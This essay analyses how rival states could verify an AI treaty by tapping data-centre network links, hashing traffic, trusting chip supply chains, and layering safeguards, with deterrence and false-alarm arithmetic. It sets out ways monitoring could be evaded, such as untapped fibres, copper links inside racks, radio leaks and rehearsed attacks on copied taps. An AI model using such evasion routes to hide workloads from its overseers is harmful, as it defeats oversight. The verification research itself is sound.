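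Recording all the traffic between units is difficult because the fibres that join one 256-chip unit to the others can carry 204.8 terabits a second, about 270,000 times the traffic the unit sends to users. Cankaya therefore proposes fitting a splitter to every fibre and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 gigabits a second, which one FPGA could handle. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's price. Taps deeper in the network cost more, mainly because they may require new transceivers.

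A joint coin flip should decide which fibres to sample. If B's device chose alone, it could send information through its choices.

A more serious problem is that A cannot store all this traffic. If B later asks about a sample, A has to recreate it exactly. A may be able to do this by exact replay when the chips are answering users, but it is harder for training. Cankaya's alternative is for the tap to store the sampled numbers themselves. B's device would then hold A's data in readable form, and A would have to rely on guarding the device as well as checking its output.

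The supply of optical switches is another constraint. Cankaya puts the world's stock of chips at 15 million H100-equivalents. Fitting one switch for every 256 chips would take about 58,600 switches, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya would start with the outside links, add storage taps within months or a year, and take several years to cover the accelerator links.

### Copper links inside racks

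A tap captures only the traffic that reaches its level of the network. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 AI chips with copper links that can carry 130 terabytes a second, and none of that traffic has to pass through a fibre.

At the speeds now coming into use, a copper link can weaken an electrical signal by 45 decibels, leaving about one part in 30,000 of its power. The receiver needs a complex signal processor to recover the data, and so would a tap. Cankaya suggests two ways to build such a tap. The maker of the switch chips could add an output that copies some of the traffic, or a retimer, a chip that cleans up a signal and sends it on, could supply the copy. The retimer would add a delay of at least 60 billionths of a second. Either option would need the chipmaker's help and take at least a year to reach production.

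Both methods make the states rely on that chipmaker. B would have to trust the switch to copy the traffic accurately, and A would have to trust it not to leak or alter anything. Splitting the switch's monitoring output would let both states see the same copy, but neither could compare it with the original signal.

The problem is growing because each new generation of rack can do more work on its own. According to Cankaya's April research note, memory per rack rises from 13.5 terabytes in the GB200 to about 21 in its successor, the Rubin NVL72, and about 150 in the planned Rubin Ultra NVL576. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* already considers serving a model with an estimated six trillion parameters from a single 72-chip rack. Cankaya expects the NVL576 to be able to train a model that would have counted as frontier in April 2026, but gives no calculation.

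If so, taps between racks would miss the exchange of gradients. B would have to rely on the storage and outside taps, which could still record the training data going in and the finished model coming out.

### Fibre links with no light to spare

The light lost in a splitter can also make a working fibre link fail. Crook and Carpenter's *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*, a paper from the fibre manufacturer Corning, explains that network engineers have to allow for this loss in a link's budget.

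For example, a common type of 400-gigabit link can lose at least 2.7 decibels and still work. A 90/10 splitter would use up much of the margin:

| Source of loss | Decibels |
|---|---|
| Four connectors | 1.40 |
| 100 metres of fibre | 0.04 |
| 90/10 splitter | 0.46 |
| Splices and imperfections in the splitter | Up to 0.30 |
| Total | Up to 2.20 |

This leaves about 0.5 decibels, which Cankaya classes as barely workable. Light levels vary widely across Meta's data centres, and lasers weaken with age, so even a small extra loss would probably cause more failures across a large network.

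The branch that goes to the monitors receives only a tenth of the light. Cankaya estimates that a sensitive receiver there would get between 0.3 decibels less than it needs and 2.7 decibels more. Splitting the light equally to give A and B a copy each would weaken each copy by another three decibels, which is too much even in the best case. More sensitive detectors gain five to eight decibels and could make up the shortfall at 400 gigabits. The fastest new links will probably need amplifiers.

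These figures apply to single-mode fibre, whose narrow core carries light along one path. Many short links use multimode fibre, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers. These links have so little light to spare that a tap works only if it takes no more than 5% of the light and the cable runs directly between machines. No suitable amplifier exists for the monitoring branch. Replacing this fibre and its transceivers would cost about 1% of the price of the facility, compared with 0.1% if A orders the right parts from the start.

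Google's latest accelerator networks are even harder to tap because light travels in both directions through the same fibre. More than 9,000 chips can share one of these networks, so a large training run could finish without sending data through a tap outside it. Elsewhere, the industry is moving to single-mode fibre, which should ease the shortage of light at the taps, but more of the work is also moving onto copper links within racks, where optical taps can't observe it.

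### Encrypted traffic

Encrypted traffic is usually no obstacle, because A can keep the keys. (The two states should generate the keys by a joint coin flip, since A could otherwise hide messages in its choice of keys.)

The exception is confidential computing, a feature of some chips that keeps encryption keys inside the hardware so that even the data centre's operator cannot read customers' data. When this feature is in use, A could keep a perfect record of its traffic and still be unable to decrypt it for the evaluation environment.

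Nvidia plans to extend this protection across its processors and the links between them. In April 2026, Cankaya expected that fast encryption of this kind would require the Rubin generation or later. At the time, Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Groq did not encrypt the links between their accelerators.

The simplest solution is for A to turn off this encryption on tapped links. Customers would then lose some protection against a dishonest operator. Cankaya argues that the taps could protect them instead, by recording any data the operator sends out. But this would help only if someone checked the records for theft as well as for treaty violations.

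### Whose chips must the states trust?

Monitoring built into AI chips would avoid the problems of copper and weak light, because the chip can record its own calculations. Baker and colleagues think it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But both states would have to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. B would also have to trust that A could not get the chip's secret key. Current chips are not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the chip's reports, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 report on verification.

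Nvidia's own monitoring relies on the same kind of trust. Its Fleet Intelligence tool checks the location of chips at cloud companies outside the United States, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported on 30 November. The tool may help against smuggling, but a rival state would have to trust Nvidia to report the results truthfully.

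A FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) uses a separate processor beside the AI chip, usually within a tamper-resistant case, to check the data going in and out of the chip. If no data can bypass the processor, the states no longer need to trust the AI chip to report on itself. Both still have to trust the processor, because it reads A's data and B relies on its findings. MIRI suggests that a separate monitor could be easier to make than an AI chip because it does less.

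| Where the monitoring happens | Whose chip A must trust | Whose chip B must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the AI chip | The AI chipmaker's | The AI chipmaker's |
| FlexHEG | The maker of the monitoring processor | The maker of the monitoring processor |
| Copper link | The switch or retimer maker's | The switch or retimer maker's, and its own |
| Fibre link, with hashes A can recompute | Its own | Its own |

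Only the fibre tap lets each state rely entirely on its own chips. The FlexHEG is second best on this measure, because two states have a much better chance of jointly inspecting a small processor than an AI accelerator or a commercial switch.

### Taps already in use

Stock exchanges have used high-speed taps for years, partly because American and European rules require precise records of trading. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange, has disclosed that it uses dozens of FPGA-based devices from Metamako, now part of Arista Networks, to record traffic without loss. Another commercial tap, the LDA NeoTap X, timestamps each packet to within 100 trillionths of a second.

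Cankaya cites these devices as evidence that mutually distrustful parties already use such technology. They are good evidence that the technology is fast and reliable, but the comparison understates how much harder a treaty would be. An exchange owns its taps and keeps them in a building it controls. Its traders may want to hide their activity, but they cannot take a tap apart overnight or corrupt the factory that made it. They also have little to fear from a leak to the exchange, which already sees their orders.

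The infodas network card addresses a more similar threat, a supplier under pressure from a hostile state. But the organisation that installs the card wants it to work, while B's tap would sit in a building run by a state that may want it to fail.

### Tests on real hardware

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, tests whether a server can hash the data on a 400-gigabit link as they arrive. A second machine generated the traffic, and a 32-core processor received and hashed it. The fastest methods kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but no method kept up with packets of 64 to 512 bytes. A programmable network card with built-in encryption hardware reached only about 162 gigabits a second. The firm has not yet tested an FPGA and thinks some plans will need one, because a server on each of 10,000 links would take up too much space.

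The results are less encouraging for passive observation than they look, because the fastest methods, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. A needs that key to recompute the output and check the tap for leaks. But with AES-GMAC, anyone who has the key can easily construct different data that give the same output, so B could no longer rely on A's records.

BLAKE3, the only method tested that works without a secret key, kept up with arriving traffic only when packets were 9,000 bytes. Packets that carry single tokens to users are about 250 bytes. Hashing them 100 at a time would help, because BLAKE3 works best on large inputs, but the server would still have to receive each small packet. An outside link that runs well below full speed would be much easier to handle.

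*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that two groups have built prototypes with physical taps, Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. The full border patrol device is less advanced. As of June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had tried it only in simulation.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simpler idea, limiting how much data groups of chips can exchange. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent two to three gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about ten kilobytes. DiLoCo, a training method in which chips exchange results much less often, cut the total from over ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But it still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, well above their proposed limit of one megabyte a second.

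A limit like this needs no hashes and reveals little about the data. However, the test software ran on the monitored machines, where A could easily falsify its reports. A secure version would need separate hardware, such as a tap, to count the traffic. It would also miss training inside a single copper-linked rack. Loading a model for ordinary use can also exceed the limit.

Sensors that measure electricity might provide some evidence from inside those racks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements, taken with Amodo's equipment, of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200. Using such a sensor would not require the switch maker's help, but B would still need to trust the electronics that record its readings.

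## How do supply-chain assurance and observation work together?

Passive observation mainly protects A, the monitored state. B, the monitoring state, still has to leave its tap in A's building and rely on seals, keys and visits to know that nobody has altered it. An agreement therefore needs both observation and supply-chain assurance, and the two states have to decide how much to spend on each.

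### Which safeguards catch which dangers?

Cankaya's April research note lists the steps each side would have to take to cheat, all of which must succeed. A would have to send instructions for a hidden workload past the outside taps, run it without leaving traces at any taps further inside, and get the results back out. B would have to plant a backdoor that survives inspection, or slip a counterfeit in among the approved taps, and then send secrets over a link that A is watching.

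The table sorts these attacks, along with honest faults, into five dangers.

| Danger | What A wants | What B wants | Supply-chain safeguards | Safeguards based on observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's tap leaks secrets | To keep its models and users' data private | To avoid a false accusation | Inspection of sample chips | A recomputes every hash |
| The tap reports falsely | To avoid blame for a fault | To learn of any forbidden workload | B's own manufacture, seals and signing key | B compares the tap with a second one on a split copy of the traffic |
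| Someone swaps the tap | To stop B installing one that leaks | To stop A installing one that ignores traffic | Seals, cameras, escorts and spot checks | A's recomputation catches a leaking substitute |
| Data bypass the tap | No hidden exit for B's device | No hidden route into or out of A's data centre | Inspection of the cabling and the building | Taps on the storage network and power sensors |
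| Several safeguards share a flaw | A check that B cannot have rigged | A check that A cannot have rigged | Parts from different suppliers | Each state repeats the work on its own computers |

Each approach catches some of what the other misses. Dismantling 100 of 1,000 taps gives A only a 10% chance of picking the single altered one. But that tap is of little use to B until it sends something out, and A's recomputation would catch the first false hash. Recomputation cannot reveal files hidden in the tap's memory, but inspectors can confirm that the chip has no room to store them.

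B has fewer overlapping protections. It can install a second tap from another supplier and compare their outputs, but A could still try to feed both taps the same harmless traffic.

### Both approaches need a guarded building

Suppose A lays one extra fibre that leaves the data centre without passing through a tap. Even a tap with a flawless chip and correct hashes would not reveal the fibre, because it covers only the traffic that reaches it. B would learn of the fibre only from inspectors, cameras or unexplained activity elsewhere in the building.

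A has a similar worry about B's equipment. A splitter on the hash link does not show whether the tap is also sending radio signals. According to Cankaya's note, one of the fastest demonstrated leaks from a computer with no network connection uses stray radio signals from its memory and carries about 1,000 bits a second over three metres. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte AI model would take about 250 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. The note suggests jamming radio signals inside the building and expects this to cost very little. A deliberately installed transmitter could be much faster, so both states would still need to search for one.

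The same guards and cameras would protect the taps, the splitters, the sealed spares and the evaluation environment. If A bribed the guards, it could defeat several safeguards at once. The states should therefore not treat custody and observation as fully independent layers.

Some of this physical security may be weaker than it looks. Johnston and Warner tested security devices at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010), they reported that most of the many hundreds of seals they had studied were easy to fake or defeat, partly because inspectors rarely had the training to spot tampering. They believed better seals were possible, but only with considerable time and money. They had fewer doubts about the two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present for any sensitive task, although they noted that hardly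 anyone had studied it. Escorts from both states would be a version of this rule.

### When does cheating not pay?

Because no combination of safeguards will catch everything, the aim is to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) addresses a similar problem in cryptography, where people want to calculate something together without showing each other their data. Most earlier methods assumed either that everyone would follow the rules or that cheats would break them regardless of the risk of getting caught. Aumann and Lindell added a covert adversary, who will break any rule but would rather not get caught. They thought this described many people in business, politics and diplomacy.

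The deterrence factor measures a method's strength as the minimum probability that the honest side will detect an attempt to cheat. Protection takes far fewer resources if some attempts can still succeed. In a method that accepts this risk, one side prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation and the other opens all but one to check them. With three copies, and each piece of input data split into three, the checker has at least a 50% chance of detecting an attempt. Raising both numbers to ten increases that minimum to about 90%.

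Whether a given chance of detection is enough depends on what the cheat stands to gain or lose. If d is the probability of detection, P the penalty and G the gain, cheating does not pay when:

d × P > G

Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 units to A and the penalty is 15 units. To deter A, B must detect more than two-thirds of attempts (10/15).

This assumes that A keeps its gain even if B catches it. If detection also takes the gain away, A receives G only when it succeeds, and the condition becomes:

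d × P > (1 − d) × G

B now needs to detect only 40% of attempts (10/25). Asharov and Orlandi's *Calling out Cheaters* derives a general version of this second condition from the payoffs for honesty, successful cheating and failed cheating. Aumann and Lindell also prefer methods that leave a detected cheat with nothing, because cheating is harder to deter if the cheat keeps the gains, just as bank robbery would be if robbers could keep the money after their arrest.

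This difference gives A another reason to check each batch of hashes before releasing it, because B would then face the penalty without gaining any secrets. B is often in a worse position, because it may discover a forbidden training run only after A has the finished model.

### Adding up the layers

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that a cheat must defeat all of them. Suppose that B's outside taps detect 50% of hidden workloads, its storage taps 40% and its power sensors 30%. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the three safeguards work independently, a hidden workload escapes all of them with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so together they detect 79%. This exceeds the 67% that B needs when A can keep its gain, which no single safeguard would reach.

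Now suppose there is a 20% chance that one hidden flaw, such as a backdoor in a shared chip or a guard who works for A, disables all three. The chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 0.79 = 63%, and cheating is worthwhile again.

Repetition normally helps B, because A has to escape detection every time. It does not help if the flaw exists:

| Number of attempts by A | Chance of at least one detection, independent layers | With a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
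|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 63% |
| 2 | 96% | 76% |
| 3 | 99% | 79% |
| Many | Close to 100% | Never above 80% |

B would therefore benefit greatly from a safeguard that does not share the flaw. Suppose B adds a whistleblower programme that detects 30% of violations without depending on any of the equipment. The chance of catching a single attempt rises from 63% to 74%. A fourth technical layer that shared the flaw would have to detect about 66% of violations to raise it as much.

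### Can the layers fail together?

The 20% in this example is arbitrary, but the safeguards could realistically share a flaw, because they could depend on the same signature scheme, power supply, chip factory or team of inspectors. Johnston and Warner list reliance on multiple layers as a warning sign of poor security, since adding a layer can be a way to avoid fixing a weak one.

Harack and colleagues propose to reduce this risk by running two systems in parallel, one using the confidential computing features of AI chips and the other using separate devices on the network. A flaw in the AI chips should not affect the network devices. However, both systems would send their evidence to the same jointly verified data centre for testing and depend on the same sort of inspections. A flaw in the data centre or the inspections could still defeat both systems.

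Baker and colleagues go further by including people. Three of their six layers rely on hardware, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. An engineer can report a secret training run without a trusted chip. But the value of such reports depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, which is hard to estimate. A small, carefully chosen team might produce no informants.

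A could also buy the same parts, build a copy of B's tap and practise attacking it for months without risking detection. If A then attacked the real tap only with a method that had worked a hundred times in the laboratory, B's chance of detecting the attack could be far below the calculated 79%. Open designs make such practice easier, but A needs to see the design before it can accept the tap.

A copy of the tap is less useful to A for practising against choices that B has not yet made, such as which records B will select next month, which spare the inspectors will dismantle or when they will arrive. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep parts of their own tests secret. Cankaya adds that a prover's attack has to succeed every time. That requirement gives B some protection even against a well-practised opponent, but only if B's layers do not all share the flaw that A has learned to exploit.

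### What should an alarm lead to?

More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the three layers has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With 20 monitored data centres, B could expect about seven false alarms a year.

Most alarms would then be false if cheating is rare. Suppose A cheats in 10 of every 1,000 months of monitoring, counted across all its sites. B can respond to any alarm or wait until at least two layers agree:

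| B responds when | Violations detected | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer raises an alarm | 79% | 3% | About 8 | About 29 |
| At least two layers do | 35% | 0.03% | 3 or 4 | Fewer than 1 |

Responding to every alarm would produce several false accusations for each correct one, while waiting for two alarms would miss most of the cheating. A sensible compromise is to ask questions after a single alarm but require more evidence for a formal charge. Even two alarms may share an innocent cause, such as a power cut.

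Baker and colleagues suggest similar steps. B would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks in one place. If that failed, it could call for a temporary halt at the data centre or impose a partial penalty.

B must also work out who was responsible, because a company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues would require companies and governments to report any violations they find. A government is likely to notice a violation on its own territory before a foreign inspector does, so its silence would suggest it was involved.

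B may be certain that A cheated but unable to prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi show that this weakens deterrence, because A's reputation suffers only with B. Under Aumann and Lindell's original scheme, an honest party could not convince a judge that the other had cheated, because the honest party could have made up the whole exchange. Asharov and Orlandi designed a scheme in which detecting a cheat produces a signed certificate that anyone can check. The certificate cannot incriminate an innocent party, and publishing it does not expose the publisher's private data.

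A tap could produce comparable evidence if both states signed each batch of hashes. But some cheating, such as swapping a device or using a secret fibre, would leave no signed record, and if B's spies discovered it, B may not want to reveal how.

A cheater might also stop cooperating just before the evidence appears. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this by making each party commit to its answers before it can know whether the other side will catch it. But a state can always switch off the power or refuse to produce a record. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat refusal as a violation in itself, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do.

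### Would anyone impose the penalty?

Deterrence also fails if A does not expect B to act. According to Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, many American analysts thought the United States might detect a Soviet violation but lack the weapons or the political will to respond. Some concluded that the treaties were a bad bargain however closely the United States monitored compliance.

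In the earlier example, the penalty for cheating was 15. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B will impose it, the expected penalty is 7.5. That is less than the gain of 10, so even certain detection would not deter A if A could keep the gain.

The penalties Baker and colleagues list include sanctions, export controls and breaking the same rule in return. Most would also hurt the state that imposed them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest AI training runs in advance. The two sides would settle beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. This would make ignoring a breach more embarrassing, but it could not force a government to act.

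The size of the gain may be a bigger problem. Daley warns that a large enough lead in AI might give one state a lasting and decisive advantage. If A believed that, perhaps no realistic penalty would deter it, and the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring. Deterrence is more plausible when both states expect any lead to be temporary.

### The least protected goal

The arithmetic so far covers only hidden workloads at data centres B knows about. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat will target the verification goal where it is least likely to get caught, so an agreement is about as strong as its least protected goal. If B would detect 79% of violations at known data centres but only 20% of hidden data centres, A's best way to cheat would be to build a hidden one, and B would gain nothing by raising the first figure to 95%.

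They mention two exceptions. The easiest violation to hide may cost more than the others, as building a secret data centre probably would. A could also commit several small violations, each under a different goal, that together amount to a large one.

This strengthens the case for whistleblowers and intelligence, which can provide evidence about all the goals. Once the taps are reasonably good, B would probably gain more from looking for hidden sites than from perfecting the taps.

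### How much certainty is enough?

Woolf writes that no treaty is completely verifiable. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration found this too weak and asked for "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that called for a political response. Woolf found that officials defending treaties before the Senate used much the same standard under either name.

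For AI, A has much less time to catch a leak than B has to detect a large project. Baker and colleagues consider work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. If B has a 40% chance of detecting such work each month, and the monthly chances are independent, its chance of detecting the work within three months is 78%. A dishonest tap could send out a one-terabyte model in under four days, so monthly checks would be too infrequent.

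Experts can estimate these chances, but how much doubt to accept is a political decision. Daley cites the test ban talks in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and neither number came from a calculation. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

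Woolf adds that a state hiding a violation may have to build special facilities and may have less confidence in weapons it cannot test openly. A hidden AI project could likewise be slower and more expensive than an open one, which would reduce the gain that B has to outweigh.

### Observation first, or trusted hardware first?

Researchers disagree about what to develop first. Cankaya recommends putting very little effort into developing general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that both rivals could trust, and relying instead on cross-checks between devices that each side trusts separately. Baker and colleagues rely more on hardware that both sides have vetted. Harack and colleagues would have the two states either jointly test the monitoring devices or jointly make them in an older factory.

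| | Cankaya | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why A can accept the tap | A recomputes its output | Both states vet the device | Both states test the device or make it together |
| Where the states test records | On computers from each state, side by side | In small clusters that both can secure | In a neutral data centre that both have verified |
| Security features in AI chips | Not needed | One of six layers | One of two parallel systems |
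| Evidence from people | Not part of the technical design | Three of six layers | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to depend on alone |

The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Cankaya's April note says that trusted chips and observation are compatible and recommends using both where possible. It favours observation in the near term because there is not yet a supply chain that both states trust. Harack and colleagues also consider speed important. They estimate that separate monitoring devices might be ready within months, while new features in AI chips would take years.

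Cankaya has the stronger case for the tap itself, because recomputation protects A without a jointly trusted factory and works even against a single altered device. But a design that relies mainly on technical checks in one guarded building is exposed to shared flaws, and the extra layers proposed by Baker and colleagues are most useful against these. They expect that the hardware layers could still be evaded until research has progressed substantially, whereas personnel programmes could offer some assurance with little preparation. Whistleblowers may be less effective in a state that can easily silence them, so the two sides might not benefit equally.

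### Avoiding "security theater"

Security theater means measures that look reassuring but would barely slow a determined attacker. Johnston and Warner list 25 warning signs of it, including urgency, great enthusiasm among developers and a lack of scrutiny from people who think like attackers. They judged that 16 signs applied to typical nuclear seal programmes and 17 to information barriers, but only six to the two-person rule. They also doubted that an inspector could ever fully trust a barrier that the host had built and operated.

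These scores are their own judgements, and they acknowledge that some of the signs also apply to good security. Even so, several fit the proposals for AI: the researchers feel great urgency, most of the designs come from people who want them to succeed, and no independent team has yet attacked a complete system. In the proposals' favour, the researchers name a specific and very capable adversary, openly list unsolved problems and ask for criticism.

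Johnston and Warner do not think security theater is always harmful. A weak measure can get inspectors into a building, where they may learn a good deal from talking to the staff. Such a measure becomes dangerous when a government mistakes it for real protection or prefers it because it is cheaper.

They recommend bringing in attackers early and repeatedly, while a device's design can still change, and not letting its developers decide whether to adopt it. For an AI agreement, the attackers should be free to target the guards, cables, taps and evaluation environment in the same exercise. Separate tests could show how often each layer works alone but might miss a flaw that disables them all.
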